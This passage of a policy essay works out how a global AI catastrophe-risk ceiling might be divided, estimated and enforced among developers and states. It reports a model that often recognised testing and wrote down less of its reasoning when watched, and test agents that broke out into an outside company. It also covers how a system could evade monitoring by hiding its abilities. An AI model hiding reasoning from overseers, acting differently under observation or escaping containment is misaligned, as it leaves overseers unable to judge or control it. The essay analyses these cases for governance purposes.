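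A developer's share could therefore be debited once for each training run and monthly for each model in use, including models that only its own staff use. The monthly debits can use up much of a share. With an equal split, each of the ten developers has 100 in a million for the 20 years. A single model debited at 0.2 in a million a month would use up 48 of that, nearly half, even if its developer never trained another.

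Developers should have to set aside allowance for training, internal use and release before training begins. A developer that had used its last permits on training would own a finished model that it couldn't legally run, and would put great pressure on assessors to find it safe. Suppose a developer sets aside two in a million for training, one for internal use and two for release. If tests then show that release would require six, the developer can get back the two it set aside for release, but it can't release the model unless it obtains another four.

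### The smallest useful share

If ten developers each produce four systems a year, they produce 800 in 20 years. Equal shares of the 0.1% are then

0.001 / 800 = 0.00000125

or 1.25 in a million for each system, covering its training and all its later use. That is less than half of the limit that Compton set for igniting the atmosphere. In one month, a company at the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% could create 8,000 times as much risk. Yet if the catastrophe in question were extinction, 1.25 in a million would still amount to about 10,000 expected deaths per system.

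Four systems a year may be too many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Fewer systems mean larger shares:

| Developers | Systems from each | Total in 20 years | Share per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 a year | 800 | 1.25 in a million |
| 10 | 1 a year | 200 | 5 in a million |
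| 3 | 1 a year | 60 | 17 in a million |
| 1 shared project | 1 a year | 20 | 50 in a million |
| 1 shared project | 1 every 5 years | 4 | 250 in a million |

The shares don't have to be equal, since a minor update should need much less than a new frontier model. But a share is useful only if someone can show that a system fits within it. Suppose the lowest risk anyone can demonstrate for a frontier system is ten in a million. The ceiling then has room for 100 such systems in 20 years, not 800. If the 193 states divided it equally, each would get about five in a million, half of what one system needs, so states would have to pool or sell their shares.

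If the lowest risk developers could demonstrate was one in 10,000 per system, the limit would allow ten systems in all. Ten developers could have one each, or they could share a project if their governments agreed. A single project could produce a system every two years, learn from each before starting the next, and avoid the danger that rivals create by racing.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* objects that proposals for an international AI project usually place all frontier development inside it, which would keep everyone else from building the most helpful systems as well as the most dangerous. It favors restricting specific abilities instead, above all the ability to do AI research. A risk budget could allow this by exempting other systems with very small risks, but it would still have to count their combined risk. For example, a thousand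 exempt systems, each with a one-in-ten-million risk, would use a tenth of the ceiling.

If no one could demonstrate a risk of one in 1,000 or lower, the ceiling would not allow even one frontier system, and a shared project wouldn't help. Current evidence suggests that no one can. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the safety tests of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

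Waiting for better safety research could take years. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months, and takes about 17 months to bring its final model within a limit of roughly 1% a month. The equal share of five in a million a year is about 24,000 times stricter. At the same pace, the developer would need another three and a half years to meet it, or about five years in total. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces danger, so five years is only a rough guide. Lifland (2026) also expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate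 an international agreement.

Halting new systems would not stop the debits for those already in use, so governments might also have to withdraw some of them. Alternatively, they could raise the ceiling. To allow one new system a year, each with a risk of one in 1,000, they would need a ceiling of 2%, 20 times the original.

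## Estimating how much of a share has been used

An assessor who deducts 0.001% from a developer's share has to be able to explain how they got that figure. In other dangerous industries, analysts describe how a disaster could happen, break it into steps and estimate the probability of each step.

### From a scenario to a probability

Nuclear engineers use an event tree to follow the consequences of a fault forward and a fault tree to trace an accident back to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues recommend this approach for AI. AI testers should also look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. For example, an assessor who considers only what a model learned in training could overlook what it can learn from long documents a user gives it.

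One scenario might be that criminals use a model to attack a power grid. The figures here are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model for such an attack | 10% | Crime and intelligence records |
| The group gets past the model's safeguards | 5% | Safeguard tests |
| The model's help makes the attack work when it would otherwise have failed | 2% | Capability tests and expert judgement |
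| Defenders fail to stop the attack before it becomes a catastrophe | 10% | Expert judgement |

Multiplying the four gives 0.001%. The assessor would do the same for every other scenario and add the results to get the system's debit.

Experts have to judge what a model's results on a capability test mean outside the test. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking task a model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. If the model completes the task, the assessor uses the higher chance.

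If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million attempts, all of them failures. Real attackers may also think of methods that the testers never tried.

Any figure in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all four were three times too low, the true risk would be 0.081%, or four-fifths of the ceiling for the whole world. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the true risk would probably be within a factor of about nine of the estimate, between 0.0001% and 0.009%. Assessors can find such a range by simulation, drawing a random value for each figure, multiplying the values together, and repeating this thousands of times.

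*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) follows similar steps for cyberattacks. It first models the risk without AI, then uses performance on hacking tests such as Cybench and BountyBench to estimate how much AI changes each factor. Human experts and language models supply the estimates. A Bayesian network, which maps how the factors influence one another, combines these estimates into a range.

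The model expresses AI's effect as a proportional increase in expected harm. To convert that increase into a debit, assessors would need to separate catastrophes from smaller losses and know how likely a catastrophe was without AI. If AI raised the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by a tenth, it would add 0.001 percentage points to a starting risk of 0.01%. With a starting risk of 1%, it would add 0.1 percentage points, which is the entire ceiling.

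Assessors have less to base an estimate on when the danger is that humans lose control of an AI system. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), researchers mostly measure warning signs one at a time, so it is unclear how to combine them. The paper divides the danger into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring, and splits these into 13 measurable aspects.

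Multiplying the chances of the three parts as if they were independent can understate the risk, because a system capable of great harm is probably also better at evading monitoring. If each part had a 10% chance, the result would be 0.1%, but it would rise to 0.8% if such a system had an 80% chance of evasion and the other two chances stayed at 10%.

### What developers and experts can supply

Developers have published few figures that an assessor could use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found that none stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable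 target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

Some policies also measured a developer's risk relative to its competitors'. Under Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its requirements if another developer had already created the same danger without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution would then be small. A debit calculated this way would shrink whenever a rival behaved worse. The review scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The review covered only published policies, so companies may have better internal estimates.

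Full disclosure would still leave gaps in these estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers can identify unprecedented dangers when records of past incidents are not representative, and how to judge safeguards that nobody has used for long.

Assessors can try to fill these gaps with expert surveys, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is among the largest. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about. After each of the first two rounds, they saw each other's answers and reasons and could change their own. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities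 such as deception or weapons development.

The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy or privacy. According to the study, these may not be equally bad. A risk budget meant to prevent mass deaths could not use the percentages unadjusted, because they also include the probability of financial or political harm.

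The percentages are also averages of personal beliefs, and the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and they were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Assessors cannot add up the 24 figures, because one disaster could belong to several categories. The survey had no question about the probability of at least one catastrophe.

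### A budget overdrawn on the first day

The chance of at least one catastrophe is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one. The panel's averages therefore imply a total risk of at least 21.5% over five years, or at least 12% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. If the risk were spread evenly over time, the world would use up its 20-year allowance of 0.1% in about a week, or about two weeks with those precautions.

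Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because they set a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths. At the lowest of these rates, developers could continue for 20 years and stay within the 0.1% limit, but at the highest they would use more than three times that limit by 2030. Whether the risk exceeds the limit from the start depends on which disasters the limit covers and whose estimates negotiators accept.

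If negotiators accepted the 12% figure, they would next have to work out how much of that risk holders could still prevent. A future training run poses no risk if nobody carries it out. If all the risk were of this kind and holders could use no more than a quarter of the ceiling in the first five years, they would have to cut the risk by 99.8%. Dividing the shares differently would change who made the cuts, but not their total size.

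Some risk would remain even if every developer stopped work, because people would still have copies of published models. If that risk alone came to 0.3% over 20 years, it would exceed the 0.1% ceiling before anyone received a share. Negotiators could raise the ceiling, or count existing hazards separately and apply the ceiling only to new ones. Under the second option, holders could still receive shares, but governments would have to tell the public that the total risk was 0.4%.

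Assessors should also credit holders for reducing existing hazards, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing software flaws that criminals could exploit with help from published models. They would have to estimate these credits as carefully as debits, because an exaggerated credit would let a holder add more risk than it had removed.

### Choosing one debit from several estimates

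Three assessors might put the risk of the same system at 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%. That is a spread of four orders of magnitude, against ten for some estimates in planetary quarantine. The debit depends on how the agreement combines them:

| Rule | Debit | Debit if the highest estimate were 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean | 3.4% | 0.37% |
| Highest estimate | 10% | 1% |

With only three assessors, a high percentile such as the 95th is close to the highest estimate. None of these rules would let a developer with a share of 0.02% run the system, although the first assessor thinks it would use only a twentieth of that share.

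Using the median favours developers when most assessors give low risk estimates and a few give much higher ones. One biased assessor can't move the median far, but raising the minority's estimates doesn't change it either. The debit would stay at 0.1% even if the third assessor's estimate rose from 10% to 50%.

Medians can also give a badly wrong total. Suppose each of three assessors thinks a different one of three systems carries a 0.1% risk and the other two carry 0.001% each. All three assessors then believe the total is 0.102%, slightly over the ceiling. But the median for each system is 0.001%, so the debits add up to only 0.003%. With means, each system's debit is 0.034%, and the debits add up to the assessors' total of 0.102%.

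The mean can also be justified because, if each assessor is equally likely to be right, the overall chance of a catastrophe is the average of their estimates. This rule favours the people exposed to the danger, because it gives weight to a serious warning even when most assessors disagree. But it also gives one assessor a lot of power. If nine assessors say 0.001% and a tenth says 10%, the mean is 1%, or ten times the world's ceiling. A government that appointed the tenth assessor could block a rival's system by having that assessor give a high estimate.

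Using a high percentile is even more cautious. It favours developers whose systems assessors have studied for years over newcomers with unfamiliar designs, and it rewards developers for funding research that settles disagreements between assessors. But the caution accumulates across systems. In the example with three systems, debiting the highest estimate for each would give a total of 0.3%, about three times any assessor's own estimate of the total.

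The mean of the assessors' estimates fits a ceiling on total probability best, provided the agreement guards against manipulation. States could jointly choose a pool of assessors and draw the panel for each system by lot. An assessor with an unusually high or low estimate would have to explain it in writing, and the panel would then estimate again, as the experts did in the Delphi survey. Automatically discarding the highest and lowest estimates would be a mistake, because with three assessors only the median would remain.

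### When an estimate changes after the risk was taken

Assessors will sometimes find that they deducted too little. Suppose they debit a system at 0.0001% a year for ten years, but after four years new tests put its risk at 0.0006% a year. The developer can avoid the extra risk in the remaining six years by withdrawing the system, but the system has already exposed the world to 0.002% more risk than the assessors debited.

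To keep total risk within the ceiling, that 0.002% has to be deducted from someone's allowance. Deducting it from the developer's allowance would encourage careful testing before release, but it would also give the developer a reason to hide later evidence of danger. It could instead come out of a common reserve, though developers would then have less reason to get the first estimate right. A sensible compromise would deduct from the developer's allowance whatever part of the 0.002% the developer knew about or could have discovered through reasonable tests, and take the rest from the reserve. If no allowance or reserve were reduced, the public would face a higher total risk than governments had promised.

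The reserve might have to be very large. If ten systems each had a debit of 0.005% and one turned out to be ten times as dangerous as estimated, the correction would be 0.045%, nearly half the ceiling.

Incidents can also lead assessors to revise their estimates. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion itself did not count against a share, because the ceiling limits only the probability of a catastrophe and the intrusion did not cause one. But the test carried some risk, and the intrusion was evidence that this risk was higher than an assessor would have estimated by assuming the agents could not get out.

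One incident can change an estimate substantially. In a simple example, assessors think there is a 90% chance that a developer's containment is good and a 10% chance that it is poor. With good containment, agents escape in 1% of test programmes, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.0001%. With poor containment, agents escape in 50% of test programmes, and the risk is 0.01%. Weighted by the chances of good and poor containment, the estimated risk is about 0.0011%. After one escape, the chance that containment is poor rises to 85%, and the estimate rises to 0.0085%, almost eight times as high. Several years without a catastrophe would hardly change the estimate.

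A fixed penalty for each incident would affect only the developer responsible, even if others used the same kind of containment. If assessors instead treat incidents as evidence of risk, they should also raise their estimates for those other developers, some of which would lose allowance because of a competitor's accident. Those developers would probably object, but their systems would be just as dangerous if nobody had learned of the accident. Assessors should debit an incident separately only if it creates a new danger, for example if escaping agents put a copy of a dangerous model where nobody can delete it.

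### Updating the account continuously

*CENTRY* would revise its estimates continuously. It monitors an AI system's inputs and outputs, without access to the system's internal workings. At each step it predicts what the system will do, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, and updates separate risk ratings for the data, hardware and model. If a rating exceeds its limit, CENTRY restricts the component responsible.

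The paper's worked example is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY gives a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant says confidently that a combination of two drugs needs no special review. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of such an answer:

−ln(0.04) ≈ 3.2

This is above the alarm level of 2.5. CENTRY then updates its ratings:

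| Component | Rating | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.977 | 0.3 |
| Hardware | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Model | 0.036 | 0.2 |

In response, it switches off an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will then fall to about 0.02.

An assessor could not deduct these ratings from a share of the 0.1%. The 0.977 is the probability that a hidden measure of data risk is above zero, not the probability of a disaster. CENTRY also defines risk as expected harm, so a system certain to cause ten deaths a year would count the same as one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, although only the second could cause a catastrophe. And because CENTRY limits the level of risk at each moment, fixing a problem frees up the budget again, whereas a holder cannot recover the part of a cumulative share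 it has already used.

The paper reports no experiments on large AI systems or standard benchmarks, and its authors chose the example's numbers for illustration. They do prove a series of mathematical guarantees, but each depends on assumptions that someone would have to check for a particular system. One guarantee divides an acceptable chance of failure, δ, equally among three components and T time steps, which allows each component

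δ / 3T

at each step. If a regulator wanted no more than a 0.1% chance that any component would exceed its limit on any day in 20 years, the allowance would be about one in 22 million. CENTRY could not underestimate the daily chance of a breach by more than that. It might also miss a system that concealed its dangerous abilities and behaved just as expected, because such a system would cause little surprise.

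### Debiting something easier to count

Negotiators could avoid many of these problems by basing debits on something that rival states can measure:

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Inspectors can check chips and electricity use | The same amount can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one |
| Scores on capability tests | They are closer to the source of the danger | A model may recognise the test and hide what it can do |
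| Failure rate of safeguards | It shows how well the protection works | The result depends on how hard the testers try |
| Number of incidents | It reflects what systems do in practice | Serious incidents are rare, and developers may not report them |

The risk from a given amount of computing power also changes over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for the same abilities each year, a model trained in year six would be as capable as one trained with 32 times as much computing power in year one. A fixed debit per unit of computing power would therefore understate the risk more each year. CENTRY includes computing power as a risk factor but treats its danger as dependent on the application.

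An agreement could combine several measures into a schedule of standard debits, as countries do when they calculate carbon emissions with a standard factor for each fuel. A model that used little computing power and scored low on tests of dangerous abilities might have a debit of 0.000001%, so a thousand such models would use a hundredth of the ceiling. Models in higher bands would have larger debits, and only those above the top band would need a full assessment.

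Developers would know most debits in advance, and rival states could check them without learning how a model works. The total would still be only an index of danger, like the result of NASA's contamination formula, and the true risk might be well above 0.1%. A mistake in one band would affect every model in it, so assessors should fully examine a random sample from each band every year and change the band's debit if the sample's average risk differs from it.

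## Whether states would keep to their shares

Even if every state accepted the assessors' debits, no court or police force could make the United States or China stay within its share. The agreement would last only while its members preferred keeping it to breaking it. To be stable, it needs states to join, comply and not keep renegotiating the shares, and it must be able to admit new members without collapsing. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. Almost every country joined the Kyoto Protocol, for example, but most had no limit to comply with.

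### When a share binds

A state gains from letting its developers take more risk, though each addition usually brings less than the one before. It also stands to lose from a catastrophe. If it considers only itself, it will allow more risk until the gain from a little more equals its own expected loss:

Bᵢ′(rᵢ) = Lᵢ

Here rᵢ is the risk that state i allows, Bᵢ′ is its gain per extra unit of risk, and Lᵢ is its loss if a catastrophe happens. Lᵢ leaves out other countries' losses. If the state counted them, the right-hand side would be larger and the state would allow less risk.

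In an example with invented figures, two identical states, A and B, split the 0.1% ceiling equally. A catastrophe would cost each of them $100 trillion, so every 0.01% of risk, whoever takes it, costs each $10 billion on average. The first 0.01% is worth about $30 billion to the state that takes it, and the value of extra risk falls by $2 billion with every 0.01% used. Without an agreement, each state goes to 0.1%, where the value of extra risk has fallen to the $10 billion it costs that state, and the total is twice the ceiling. If each state also counted the other's losses, both would stop at 0.05%, which is their share.

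A share of 0.05% therefore binds, because each state would like to use more. If A breaks the agreement and goes to 0.1%, it gains $25 billion and B loses $50 billion. Compared with both keeping to their shares, the outcomes are:

| | B keeps to its share | B goes to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its share | no change | A −$50 billion, B +$25 billion |
| A goes to 0.1% | A +$25 billion, B −$50 billion | A −$25 billion, B −$25 billion |

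Each state is better off breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

The dilemma disappears if states have more to lose. If a catastrophe cost each of them $200 trillion, both would stop at 0.05% without a treaty. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the economists' term "privileged group" to states with enough resources and incentive to provide a public good whatever others do. They also warn that great powers acting separately may still provoke one another to race.

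If each life is valued at $1 million, extinction would cost the United States about $340 trillion, and a government with the gains in this example would take no risk at all. But a government acts on its own estimate of the risk. If A thought the assessors' debits were ten times too high, it would want to go to 0.145%, further than if it trusted them.

### How the division affects the temptation to break it

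A state with a small share has more to gain by exceeding it. In the example, a state whose share is s hundredths of a percent gains (10 − s)² billion dollars by going to 0.1%. If the United States and China both had these gains and losses, their temptations would be:

| Division | US share | US gain from a breach | China's share | China's gain from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.075% | $6 billion | 0.015% | $72 billion |
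| Population | 0.0042% | $92 billion | 0.0172% | $69 billion |
| The space powers' split | 0.044% | $31 billion | 0.044% | $31 billion |

A breach by one state is enough to exceed the ceiling, so the agreement depends on the restraint of the state with the most to gain from breaking it. By that standard, the space powers' split is easily the best of the three. If the United States could earn more than China from the same risk, the most stable division would shift somewhat towards the United States, but probably nowhere near as far as five to one.

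### Punishing a breach

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can deter breaches by threatening to retaliate. Suppose A and B renew their agreement every period, and each would abandon its limit for good if the other broke its own. A state that cheated would gain $25 billion once and then lose $25 billion in every later period. Cheating pays only if the state values the next period less than half as much as the present one. With 20-year periods and an annual discount rate of 5%, the next period counts for only 38% as much as the present one, so the threat fails. If each period lasted one year, the next would count for 95% as much, and the threat would work.

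But B punishes A by taking more risk, which also endangers B. After a breach, both would do better to forgive and start again, and a state that expects forgiveness has little to fear from breaking the agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) therefore considered only punishments that countries would still want to carry out after a breach. He found that agreements that rely on such punishments can achieve little if many countries share the resource.

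States would do better to punish a breach with tariffs or a ban on chip sales, which don't add to AI risk. Some might threaten sabotage instead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects this way. They think it would be stable only if governments could monitor rival projects and were able to sabotage them, and they rate the risk of war as high.

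### Why large agreements tend to be weak

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, calls a treaty self-enforcing if no country wants to join or leave, the members don't want to change its terms, and outsiders don't want to change what they do. In the standard model of emissions cuts, such a treaty can have at most three members.

A simple example shows why. Suppose each unit of cuts benefits every country by 1, and making q units of cuts costs a country q²/2. A country on its own would cut one unit. Treaty members take account of each other's benefits, so each cuts as many units as there are members. In a treaty of four, each member cuts four units at a cost of 8. If one leaves, it cuts one unit at a cost of 0.5, saving 7.5. The other three reduce their cuts to three units each, so total cuts fall from 16 to 10 and the country that left loses 6 in benefits, for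 a net gain of 1.5. In a treaty of three, a country that left would save 4 and lose 4, so it would gain nothing by leaving.

AI is well suited to a treaty among a few states, because two states have about nine-tenths of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data, and most of the others could not use up a share of the risk limit if they had one. This advantage would shrink if frontier AI became cheap enough for ten or twenty states to build.

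### A ceiling is not a cliff

Barrett is more hopeful when countries know exactly where disaster begins. He describes an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six students each received €40 and could pay some of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing the rest. The students could not talk to each other, and only five of ten groups reached the target.

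Barrett argues that a treaty could have solved the problem. If all six sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one drops out, the other five can pay in €84 between them, leaving the one that left to pay the missing €36. It then has €4 left if it pays, or a 10% chance of keeping €40 if it doesn't, which is also worth €4 on average. Either way it can expect less than the €20 it would have kept by staying in, which is why Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces" the agreement in such cases.

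Even then, the loss has to be large. In an example with 20 countries, Barrett finds that avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50 units. But a country that dropped out would gain 420.5 units, before counting its loss from the catastrophe. If that loss is between 50 and 420.5 units, the arrangement fails except in special circumstances, even though all 20 countries would gain from it.

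In the experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups that knew the threshold for disaster were almost certain to stay on the safe side of it, even when they did not know how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation broke down when they did not know where the threshold was. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold and found that cooperation shifted sharply from success to failure once uncertainty passed a certain level. People who are unsure of the threshold in such experiments also tend to pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge.

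Negotiators choose the 0.1% ceiling, and nothing in particular happens when the total risk passes from 0.099% to 0.101%, so the ceiling does not mark a threshold for catastrophe. Each extra bit of risk makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. This is like Barrett's model with an uncertain threshold, where each country weighs only its own part of the loss. States that fear a catastrophe therefore have a reason to want an agreement, but each has little reason to keep to the exact figure.

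Negotiators can create their own threshold by making it worthwhile for states to join once enough others have joined. Barrett credits part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to trade restrictions that had this effect. An AI agreement could let members sell advanced chips only to other members in good standing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", the properties such a rule needs. The rule would work best on states that import their chips and worst on the United States, and on China if it could make its own.

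### Kyoto and Paris

In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol did this, and no president asked the Senate to ratify it. The Senate objected more to how the limits were divided than to the total, and a leading AI state could easily make the same objection to shares based on population.

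Canada did ratify Kyoto and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose. In December 2011 it gave notice that it was withdrawing, and it left a year later, just before the first period ended. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. But no country had to accept a target for that period, and Japan and Russia, which stayed in the treaty, did not. Barrett blames Kyoto's failure mainly on the lack of a way to enforce it.

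Under a similar penalty for AI, a state that exceeded its current share by 0.01% would lose 0.013% from its next one. This would deter only states that expected to want another share. A deposit paid on joining would be harder to escape, because the other members would already have the money.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own pledges, renew them every five years, and face no penalty for falling short. Nearly every country joined, although the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. Paris did better than Kyoto on membership by giving up any agreed division of emissions cuts. The pledges don't add up to what the temperature goal requires, but the agreement's defenders hope that governments will raise them each round as clean technology gets cheaper. If five states each declared a 0.05% risk of AI catastrophe as their share, they would together allow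 0.25% without any of them breaking its pledge. A catastrophe might also happen before a second round of pledges could lower that total.

Canada produces less than 2% of the world's emissions, so its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol hardly affected the climate. A single large AI developer could use up the whole world's allowance of catastrophic risk, so the other members of an AI agreement would be much less able to tolerate a defection.

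### Making room for a newcomer

Suppose C, a third state identical to A and B, learns to build frontier systems. If C stays outside the agreement and runs a risk of 0.1% while A and B keep to 0.05% each, the total is 0.2%. If all three instead take a third of the ceiling each, A and B are each $64 billion better off than with C outside, because the fall in risk is worth more to them than the allowance they give up. C is $11 billion worse off, so A and B could pay it to join and still be much better off themselves.

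The payment would encourage other states to start frontier programmes, or pretend to, in order to be bought out, so newcomers may be harder to absorb than this suggests. Smaller shares are also harder to keep to. A state with a third of the ceiling gains $44 billion by breaking the agreement, compared with $25 billion when there were only two states. A reserve set aside at the start would spare A and B from giving up allowance later, but shares would be smaller from the first day.

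### When the leader takes the prize

So far we have assumed that a state that exceeds its share gains only ordinary profits. If the first state to build a very powerful AI could dominate the others, it would have much more to gain, and the others might never get the chance to retaliate.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3 in ability. If each team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each regards a rival's safe victory as half as good as its own, the leader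 can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between them, and more information about their abilities. The effect of information could be a problem for an agreement that depends on inspection, because a state that learns it is just behind may be more tempted to cheat than one that doesn't know where it stands. But the teams in the model have no agreement, so they can use information only to race. Inspectors could also count chips and training runs without telling each side how capable the other's AI models are.

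The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. In its model, two states decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both. If the states fear catastrophe enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less, three outcomes are possible: both pause if each trusts the other to, the leader pauses while the weaker state races, or both race. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. Pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible.

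A stripped-down version shows how far fear can take them. Suppose the two states are equal, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. Count a safe victory as 1 and a catastrophe as −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning eventually, worth 0.5. Racing alone, with a risk p, is worth (1 − p) − pC. It pays whenever

p < 0.5 / (1 + C)

If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, a state will not race when the risk of catastrophe is above about 4.5%, so fear would prevent a race at 15%. But to deter a state from taking a 0.1% risk, the catastrophe would have to be 499 times as bad as victory is good. Some governments might consider extinction that bad, but hardly any would think the same of an accident that killed a hundred people, which some current laws would count as a catastrophe.

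The best reason to expect restraint is that a catastrophe would also harm the state that broke the agreement. This gives states a much stronger reason to avoid a reckless race than to stay within a strict ceiling. The stricter the ceiling, the less a state risks by slightly exceeding it, and the more the agreement has to rely on inspection and penalties.

### Catching a breach in time

Inspection deters only if the other side can respond before the violator has won. Gan calculates the time available to respond in *Agreements Have a Clock*, his model of a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster the follower could catch up by secretly restarting. After a 24-month pause, it could do so in less than six months.

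The shorter the warning, the more monitoring it takes to deter a secret restart. In Gan's example, the follower could catch up in 6.89 months once the pause had lasted 18.9 months, and monitoring would then cost more than cooperation was worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, there could be no pause. A pause would be harder to sustain between two countries with equal computing power, because from the start the follower could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

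Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and he models a complete pause rather than a division into shares. But the problem he identifies would affect shares too, and 18.9 months is far short of 20 years. An agreement that let chip stocks double every six months would need ever closer monitoring to stay as reliable as it was when states signed it. Limiting the number of chips as well as the risk would slow the loss of reliability. Gan also finds that matching, verified safety research by both sides would extend the pause to 25.5 months.

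*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement that relies only on verification may deter sudden defection better than it appears to, because if inspectors learned of a breach almost at once, the defector would have to win within hours, which is very unlikely.

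Quick detection does more to protect other states from losing the race than to keep total risk under the ceiling. A company that ran a risk of 1% a month would use up a third of the world's 20-year allowance in a single day. Even if inspectors stopped it that evening, they couldn't undo the risk it had already taken. An agreement would therefore need to require inspectors' approval before chips could be used for the largest training runs.

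### Relaxing safeguards because others have

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer drop a safeguard if a rival without that safeguard has already created the same danger, on the grounds that the developer would then add little to the total risk. In 1967, scientists made the same argument to NASA when they wanted to relax spacecraft sterilisation because of Soviet flights.

The argument that a new system adds little to the existing danger is sometimes sound. If anyone can already download a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, a second model that gives the same people the same help adds little danger. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, a second careless developer adds almost as much risk as the first. A clause that treats both cases alike will allow too much risk from loss of control.

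The clause also lets one developer's breach spread to the others. Suppose five developers have shares of 0.02% each, and each may match the least careful of them. If one goes to 0.1% and the rest follow, the total rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and the followers add four times as much risk as the first developer did. The prospect of this might deter the first breach, but developers who retaliate this way also endanger themselves.

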